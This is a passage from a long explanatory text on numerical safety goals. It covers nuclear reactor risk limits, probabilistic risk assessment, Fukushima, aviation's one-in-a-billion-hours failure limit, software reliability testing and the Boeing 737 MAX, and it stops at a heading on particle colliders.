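In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority objected that there is no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed judging every accident by both its size and its frequency. He plotted the release of radioactive iodine-131 against the frequency he thought acceptable on a log-log graph, and drew a limit line with a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times rarer (10^1.5). The line is steeper than the one in the British guidance on chemical sites, so it builds in some extra aversion to big accidents.

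Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, calculated the highest risk to any one person from a reactor that kept to this line, and suggested that it would be negligible. But if a designer checks accidents against the line one by one, a plant with fifty kinds of accident, each just below the line, would pass even though its total risk was fifty times that of a plant with only one such kind.

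American regulators took up numerical goals after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, drafted a first set in 1980. The draft gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000. This weighting did not survive into the policy that the NRC adopted in August 1986, which has two numerical objectives:

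- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the objectives, set at 0.1% of these rates, are 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. Many in the industry had asked for 1% instead. The NRC chose the lower figure so that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern, but added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. It did not derive the number by balancing costs against losses, as van Dantzig did. The objectives also do not depend on how many people live nearby, as the advisory committee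 pointed out about the cancer goal in 1985.

To calculate a person's risk of death from a reactor accident, analysts have to model how the weather spreads radioactive material and how people evacuate. They usually stop earlier, at the frequency of core damage or of a large early release. Core damage means that the fuel overheats and starts to break up or melt, and the NRC's working limit for it is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The limit for a large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can leave, is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. This second limit comes from the health objective. If an average person within a mile has a 1 in 20 chance of dying in such a release, the risk is 1/100,000 × 1/20, which equals the objective of 5 in 10 million.

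The core damage figure was derived less strictly, and it partly reflects what analysts thought they could demonstrate. An industry group proposed the same number in 1981 so that accidents like Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all reactors. The advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the frequency was much lower than 1 in 10,000, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures.

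Britain uses two numbers, a limit above which risk is intolerable and a lower level below which it is broadly acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published them for nuclear power in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor asked for them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now applies a version of them in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. Inspectors do not normally press for further reductions below the lower level, although the legal duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable still applies.

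| Measure | Yearly goal or limits |
|---|---|
| US: prompt death, average person within 1 mile | 1 in 2 million |
| US: fatal cancer, people within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 |
| US: core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| US: large early release, per reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Britain: death of a person off site from accidents | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million |
| Britain: accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million |

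The British upper limit can stop a plant. The American goals have less legal force, because the NRC does not allow a licensing decision to be based on them alone.

### A small risk assessment

Comparing a plant with any of these numbers requires an estimate of how often its core will be damaged. The standard method is *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts start with an initiating event, use an *event tree* to trace what could happen next, and use *fault trees* to work out the probability that each safety system fails.

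A hypothetical plant loses its connection to the grid once every ten years. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. Two diesel generators are designed to start automatically, and either one can power the pumps. If neither works, batteries give the operators a few hours to restore power, but the operators fail one time in ten.

The fault tree for "no diesel power" has two routes. Each diesel fails independently in 1 start out of 50, so both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A shared fault, such as bad fuel in a common tank, stops both at once with probability 0.004. The total is about 0.0044. The event tree then has three branches:

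| Diesel power | Power restored in time | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Core safe | about 1 in 10 |
| No | Yes | Core safe | about 1 in 2,500 |
| No | No | Core damage | about 1 in 23,000 |

The last figure is 0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.1 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, well below 1 in 10,000. An analyst who overlooked the shared fault would get 1 in 250,000. Redundant equipment looks extremely reliable if its failures are independent, but most of this plant's risk comes from the shared fault. A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences.

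### The mean and the median

Analysts usually describe their uncertainty about failure rates like these with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. They state a median and an error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Suppose the error factor is 3 for both the loss of the grid and the failure to restore power, and 10 for the shared diesel fault, on which there is little data. The independent failures add little, so this calculation includes only the route through the shared fault, with the figures above as medians.

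The spread of each logarithm is σ = ln(error factor)/1.645, which gives 0.67, 0.67 and 1.40. When independent lognormal quantities are multiplied together, the squares of their spreads add up, so for the frequency of core damage

σ² = 0.446 + 0.446 + 1.959 = 2.85, and mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = median × 4.16.

The median frequency is 0.1 × 0.004 × 0.1, or 1 in 25,000, and the mean is 1 in 6,000. The plant therefore meets the 1 in 10,000 limit if judged by its median, but not if judged by its mean. For larger assessments, where no such formula is available, analysts estimate the distribution by drawing thousands of random sets of failure rates, and the mean again exceeds the median.

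The NRC chose the mean in 1986, and there is a good argument for it. The mean is the probability of core damage in the coming year given what the analyst knows and doesn't know, and an insurer would have to base the price of cover on it. Using the mean also penalises uncertainty. If the error factor for the shared fault were 30 instead of 10, the median would stay at 1 in 25,000 but the mean would rise to about 1 in 1,900.

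The mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution the analyst knows least about. In this example, the highest 5% of possible frequencies contributes 52% of the mean. An analyst who cuts off frequencies above the 95th percentile (about 1 in 1,550) as unrealistic gets a mean of 1 in 11,800, and the plant passes. The lognormal shape is an assumption, and few plants have the data to test it at such high frequencies.

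### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bands

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed for the NRC in 1975. The team studied two American plants in detail and estimated the median frequency of core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. If the distribution is lognormal and the upper bound is its 95th percentile, the mean is about 1 in 11,000. The study's widely read summary compared the risk of a hundred reactors killing many people with the risk of meteorites doing so.

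After the work drew strong criticism, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In its 1978 report, the group praised the event trees and fault trees and said regulators should use them more. It was certain that the error bands were too narrow, but it could not tell by how much, or whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low. It blamed sparse data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step to the next.

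Error bands that are too narrow make the estimated mean too low, even if the median is right. If the upper bound should have been 20 times the median instead of 6 times, then with the same median the mean rises from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 3,800, well above the limit that the NRC later adopted.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island began two months later, when a valve stuck open and operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk. The study was therefore a better guide to which failures mattered than to how often they would occur.

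### Which errors a sensitivity analysis can find

Specialists separate three kinds of uncertainty. *Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about numbers, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. Sensitivity analysis works well for this kind. In the small example, the shared fault accounts for 69% of the variance in the logarithm of the core damage frequency, so the operator should spend its testing budget on that fault.

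*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about how to represent the plant, for instance whether two failures are independent or how molten fuel erodes a concrete floor. Different models may give very different results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry, gives the example of Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was twice as likely.

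*Completeness uncertainty* concerns scenarios that are missing from the assessment. Widening the range of values for the diesels will not reveal a flood that nobody put in the tree. The advisory committee warned the NRC in 1987 of "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" and told it to leave enough margin for it in its regulations. The NRC deliberately left sabotage out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. In 1990 all the commissioners agreed that how well people run a plant is vital to its safety, but that nobody could quantify it as they could the other objectives.

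Working backward from the limit shows how much risk the omissions can add. The invented plant has a point estimate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year and a limit of 10 × 10⁻⁵, so everything left out of the tree may add at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 18,000 a year. The operator must therefore be confident that the floods, fires and human errors missing from the analysis would together wreck the core no more than once in 18,000 years on average. The calculation cannot show whether this is true, and it assumes that the rest of the analysis is sound, which physicists had to examine more closely for particle colliders.

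### The wave at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. When the government licensed the plant's first reactor in 1966, the design tsunami was 3.1 m, the height a wave from the 1960 Chilean earthquake had reached at a port to the south. The builders cut a high bluff down to about 10 m above the sea for the first four reactors and put the seawater pumps at 4 m. TEPCO raised its estimate of the largest tsunami to 5.7 m in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 m in 2009.

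That method started from earthquakes that had already happened on each part of the coast. The record off Fukushima held nothing comparable to the 1896 earthquake farther north, whose tsunami killed about 22,000 people. In July 2002, a government panel of seismologists said instead that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northern Japan. The panel counted three large tsunami earthquakes along the whole trench in about 400 years. It put the chance of one in the next 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch, which corresponds to about once in 530 years for that stretch. The panel later rated its confidence in the estimate as fairly low.

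In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled an earthquake like that of 1896 in the trench off Fukushima. The simulated tsunami reached 15.7 m on the southern side of the site. A separate calculation based on the tsunami of 869, which had left sand far inland on the plain around Sendai, gave about 9 m. TEPCO's managers regarded the 15.7 m figure as a trial calculation without an established basis and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further. They reported the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011.

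Four days later, an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the area around the first four reactors to between 11.5 and 15.5 m above the reference level and submerged generators, switchgear and batteries. Only one of the thirteen diesel generators on the site remained usable. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. In the terms of the small example, the tsunami was the shared fault, and it also made restoring power in time much harder.

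Hazard studies had assumed that the trench off north-eastern Japan would break one segment at a time, with earthquakes up to about magnitude 8.2. In 2011 a stretch about 500 km long broke at once and released about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake. Seismologists describe the frequency of earthquakes with a straight line like Wemelsfelder's for tides, on which each extra unit of magnitude makes an earthquake about ten times rarer. If a coast has an earthquake of magnitude 8 or larger every 50 years, the line gives one of magnitude 9 or larger every 500 years. If the line is capped at 8.2, the analysis will never produce a magnitude 9, however much the analyst varies the slope of the line and the rate of earthquakes below the cap.

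The cap was open to doubt before 2011. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake exceeded magnitude 9 in a place where an influential theory had not predicted one that large. In 2008 the geophysicist Robert McCaffrey argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake at any such plate boundary.

TEPCO's 15.7 m estimate came from an earthquake below the cap, though, so the disaster can't be put down entirely to an unforeseeable magnitude 9. If such an earthquake strikes off Fukushima once in 530 years, and only one in ten of these floods the plant badly enough to damage a core, the frequency of core damage is 1 in 5,300 a year. That is nearly twice the American limit for all causes together, so the plant would still exceed the limit even if the panel's estimate were almost twice the true frequency of such earthquakes.

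Acting on the estimate might not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court, rejecting a claim against the government, held that a sea wall designed for the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was larger than calculated and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought that the regulator should also have required watertight buildings, and that these could have prevented the accident. His view seems stronger if the hazard estimate is in doubt, because a generator in a dry room on high ground helps whatever the wave's height or direction. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, stood at 14.8 m and met a wave of about 13 m. It kept one of its power lines and shut down safely.

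No one died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, but more than 150,000 people left their homes. The American goals cover prompt deaths and cancers but include no number for lost land. In 2000, NRC staff suggested adding a general statement about harm to the environment. They proposed no numerical goal because they considered forecasts of contamination too uncertain, and the Commission never issued the revised policy. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changes that would give economic damage more weight, but in 2013 the Commission decided only to update its cost-benefit guidance. Japan's new regulator went further that year and adopted a goal for contamination. Under that goal, a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly a hundredth of what escaped at Fukushima, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

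### Predictions and the count of melted cores

The world's commercial power reactors have had three major core-melt accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, analysts can compare this count with the frequencies they have predicted or adopted as goals.

| Frequency per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
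|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC limit) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study median) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (industry goal for newer designs) | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is compatible with the NRC's limit and does not rule out the 1975 estimate. It does rule out 1 in 100,000 as an average for the reactors that have run, though designers adopted that goal for later plants. Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300.

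Counting melted cores instead of accidents gives five, or 1 in 4,000, but the same tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence. They do expose a gap in the goals, because a limit per reactor counts three meltdowns at one site in one week the same as three in different decades.

Critics object to pooling reactors of different kinds, and they are right that the average is not the risk of a particular plant. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, and it had no containment building of the Western type. American regulators changed operator training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and most plants are not on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. Leaving out Chernobyl and reactors of its type gives about 1 in 10,000. Also removing Three Mile Island because the industry has learned from it, and Fukushima because of its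 location, leaves no accidents and an estimated rate of zero, which nobody believes. Each accident exposed something that operators or regulators had missed or discounted. A pooled count is crude, but it includes the effects of such mistakes, whereas a plant's own risk assessment includes only the scenarios on its list.

### Safety goals in 2026

The NRC has not changed its safety goal policy since 1986. In 2001 the Commission rejected a revision that would have added the limits on core damage and large early release. New licensing rules have made the goals less central for some future plants. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) describes an optional licensing route for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March. Applicants who use this route must propose a comprehensive measure of risk and a target for it. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained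 that the 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice but that applicants may suggest others. One reason for this flexibility is that "core damage" may have no useful meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already a molten salt.

The Union of Concerned Scientists complained during the consultation that the requirement was too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* similarly objects that the rule does not clearly define "safe enough", so most developers will probably fall back on the old benchmarks to avoid trouble. The NRC answers that the rules as a whole, rather than any single requirement, determine whether a plant is safe enough. Its staff will still have to judge each proposed measure, and the choice between a mean and a median shows how much can depend on that judgement.

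An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to rewrite its regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported at the end of October that the first major change to the reactor regulations under the order was final. The change lets applicants rely on test data from government demonstration reactors. A much larger proposal, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, put at 553 pages, has a different aim. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". In 1987 the advisory committee wanted margins in the regulations because risk assessments leave things out. Some of the conservatism may well be wasteful, but an assessment cannot show that a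 margin is unnecessary if the margin is there to cover what the assessment omits.

The committee's role is shrinking too. In March 2026 the NRC's list of planned rules included one titled "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The version announced on 12 November is milder. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change.

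## Airliners: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a limit for each *failure condition*, whereas the NRC's core damage limit applies to a whole reactor. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures can put the aircraft in, such as loss of elevator control. If the condition would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, regulators class it as catastrophic and require it to be "extremely improbable". That means an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 300 years to fly that many hours.

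### Where the billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took it over in 1982 and recounts its history in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. System failures should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every catastrophic failure condition to check this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

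limit = accident rate × share due to systems ÷ number of conditions = 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Doubling the value of a polder barely raised van Dantzig's dike, but here the limit moves in proportion to each input.

| Input changed | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Four severe accidents per million hours, not one | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Systems cause 20% of accidents, not 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One severe accident per 10 million hours | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
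| 1,000 catastrophic conditions, not 100 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first row has some historical support. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours when regulators set the target at one per 10 million, because they wanted flying to become safer. The two histories give the same limit but disagree about whether regulators meant it to hold risk steady or to cut it by three-quarters.

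The number of catastrophic conditions is the weakest input because regulators assumed it rather than counting them. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each just met the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million flight hours, which equals the accident rate from all causes that the calculation started with.

### The current American rule

In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* revised the regulation and standardised how manufacturers assess different systems, including flight controls and engines. The guidance, which followed three days later, ties the permitted probability of a failure to the severity of its effect.

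| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew can't be relied on to cope, a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limits are approximate. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are seldom precise.

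It is also a requirement that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The manufacturer has to assume that any one part will fail and show that the aircraft survives. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance that the 2024 revision replaced, already told designers to assume single failures regardless of their probability.

Another rule covers failures that nobody notices. Suppose a backup valve can fail silently, and an aircraft crashes if the main valve then fails too. If the backup is broken one hour in a million and the main valve fails once in 1,000 hours, the average risk of a crash across the fleet is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the design seems to pass. But an aircraft with a broken backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing every hour. The FAA therefore requires that the remaining risk be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour once the hidden failure has happened,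 and that the hidden failure be present no more than one-thousandth of the time.

Even a design that meets every limit may have accidents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Such a fleet flies about 100 million hours in that time. If 100 failure conditions were all at that limit, one would expect ten catastrophes. The FAA says its numbers are aids to engineering judgement, not the accident rate it expects.

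### Three billion hours

Suppose aircraft of one type fly n hours and a certain failure never occurs. If its probability is p in every hour, independently, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is −3.00.

To support a bound of 10⁻⁹, n must be three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft flew a total of 100 million hours over their whole lives without a failure, that record would support a bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is thirty times too weak. It would also be complete only when the aircraft retired. One failure raises the required hours from 3/p to 4.7/p. Better instruments would not change these figures, because they follow from the arithmetic of rare events.

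For hardware, engineers get round the problem by testing the parts and combining the results in fault trees. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which is feasible with a hundred pumps. The method is weaker when a shared fault can disable several parts, as with the diesel generators in the nuclear example. Two independent pumps would both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but if one pump failure in a thousand also disables the other pump, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

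### Software

Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and particular inputs trigger them, so two computers running the same program fail together. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found that each ultimately required an impossible amount of testing.

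Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years. They also used data from six programs to examine whether engineers could show sooner that a program meets the target by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

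Frequent bugs show up first, so reliability grows more slowly than testing time. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computers vote on the result. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and receives one input per second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together in an hour is about 1 in 93 million. If they all fail on the same inputs, the chance is about 1 in 280. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than would be expected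 if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so teams working separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

A short test can miss this dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. An analyst who therefore assumed independence would report a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

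The limit depends on how often the software receives inputs. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of 16 days. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but add that doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

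In practice, the FAA asks for more rigorous development and checking of complex software as the possible effects of failure become more severe, rather than asking for a failure probability. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase, the regulator requires a very low probability of failure that nobody can prove, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

### Starting from a partial belief

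Besides test results, engineers usually know how carefully a team worked and how its earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a *prior*, a complete probability distribution for the failure rate before testing. Few engineers could honestly specify one. They might say only that they are 90% sure the rate is no higher than some value.

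*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses that one statement and assumes the worst about everything else. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Many priors fit the statement. To find the one that gives least support to the claim after n hours without failure, consider the two parts separately:

- The share θ lies somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean record counts least in its favour at ε itself, where failures are most likely.
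- The share 1 − θ hurts the claim only if it lies above p. It is hardest to rule out just above p, where a clean record is most likely.

So the worst prior has all its weight on two points, and the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Take an airliner system with p = 10⁻⁹, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and θ = 0.9. After 100 million failure-free hours, the two powers are e^(−0.01) = 0.990 and e^(−0.1) = 0.905, and the confidence is 0.891/(0.891 + 0.0905) = 90.8%. Confidence has risen by less than one percentage point over the whole life of a large fleet. Reaching 95% would take 830 million failure-free hours, or 3.3 billion for an assessor who started at 50%.

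A smooth prior gives a very different result. The table compares three priors that all put 90% probability on rates up to 10⁻¹⁰ and shows the resulting confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹.

| Prior | Before testing | After 100 million clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 99.99999999% | 99.99999999% |
| Lognormal, median 10⁻¹¹ | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Worst case | 90% | 90.8% |

An engineer who picks the exponential for convenience assumes, before any test, that the chance of missing the target is one in 10 billion. No evidence supports that figure. It comes from the curve's thin tail, and the tests hardly change it.

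The conservative method can require more or less testing than the alternatives, depending on the developer's prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), with a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in America. A developer who is 90% sure beforehand that a car is a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it meets the target. A developer who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and so gives almost no weight to very safe cars, requires 275 million.

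Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, supporting a target of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 3.9 billion miles with the conservative method and 1.15 billion with the uniform prior. The worst case now assumes that if the car is good, it is almost perfect, with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the lowest they consider possible. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the bad alternative. Raising that floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the conservative requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, although the floor has no effect when there are no deaths.

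They also considered what happens when a new version replaces the one that built up the record. If the new version is certainly no worse, the old 69 million miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure of this, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the original did. Manufacturers who rely on an earlier model's record need to be very sure that the changes did not make the new one less safe.

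*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method by deriving the worst case when an assessor states probabilities for any number of failure-rate ranges and wants to know the chance that the next m uses will all succeed. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and it has just handled 10,000 without failing. The paper's formula gives at least an 88% chance that it will handle the next 10,000. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% of probability at about one failure in 12,000 uses, because a program with that failure rate could plausibly pass the first 10,000 uses and still fail in the next 10,000. For a claim that the failure rate is below a fixed bound, the worst prior instead puts the doubt just above the bound, so a prior that is cautious for one claim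 can be too optimistic for another.

All these calculations also depend on whether the tests are independent. If hours come in blocks of ten that succeed or fail together, n hours contain only n/10 independent tests, and the classical bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the conservative approach without assuming independence, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. The conservative approach removes one unsupported assumption, about the shape of the prior, but the assessor still has to justify the model of the tests.

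### The Boeing 737 MAX

The discussion so far has taken the severity class as given, but in the case of the 737 MAX the class was wrong. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS took its reading from a single sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

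Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. That set the limit at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the ban on single failures did not apply because it covers only catastrophic conditions. A catastrophic classification would have made the limit 10,000 times stricter and ruled out a design that depended on one sensor, however reliable the sensor was.

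MCAS probably met the limit for its class. By March 2019 the MAX had made roughly half a million flights, or 1.25 million hours at two and a half hours each. In that time, false readings triggered MCAS on three known flights: the two that crashed and a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, whose crew landed. That is about once in 400,000 hours, a quarter of the rate allowed for a "major" failure. At that frequency, to keep crashes to one in a billion hours, crews could have lost the aircraft in no more than one of every 2,500 activations, but they lost it in two of the three.

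The US National Transportation Safety Board explained part of the gap in September 2019. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it triggered MCAS without simulating the faulty sensor behind it. On the real flights, the same sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, which made the danger harder to understand. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

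Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification, and the 2024 guidance implements its requirement that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers must now check that crews will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and consider what happens if they don't. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If specialists judge that crews can recognise the warning and manage the workload, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly, which amounts to giving that response a probability of one. The expert review is an improvement, but a calculation to nine decimal places can still depend on a human response that nobody has quantified.

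### What keeps airliners safe

Many engineers would reply that the number was never meant to ensure safety by itself. Airliners are safe because designers assume that parts will fail, install backups, keep those backups apart, and change the design or the training when an incident reveals a weakness. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde figures because experience in service shows that this combination works. It also tells manufacturers that meeting 10⁻⁹ in a calculation is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Where nobody can validate critical data, the manufacturer must build in extra margin or show that the conclusion is "insensitive to that uncertainty".

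This reply is fairly persuasive. The ban on single failures doesn't rely on a probability estimate, so an error in the tail can't undermine it. But it does rely on a correct severity class, which the MAX lacked. Learning from incidents was also too slow to prevent a second crash, five months after the first. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the aircraft keep flying. That winter it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

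Motet and Bieder (2017) object in *The Illusion of Risk Control* that thresholds such as 10⁻⁹ assume a complete list of the circumstances that lead to accidents. The NRC's advisers also worried that such a list would be incomplete. Separated backups, like the margins those advisers wanted, give some protection against circumstances the list omits.

Some people used Littlewood and Strigini's work to defend existing practice, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini were unhappy with this use. They argue that choosing between two sets of practices still requires some estimate of which leads to fewer accidents. After 20 years, the industry had collected little evidence on this, including on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false. Their earlier paper had instead suggested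 admitting that confidence is limited, setting a less strict requirement for a new system at first, and treating the decision to accept it as political.

A long service record is the best evidence that the practices work, but only for the aircraft that built it up. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's regulator plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, and some people have proposed copying it for AI. Neither has decades of airline service behind it, so the argument that they are safe would have to rely more on the number than it ever did for airliners.

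## Particle colliders: when the safety argument itself may be wrong
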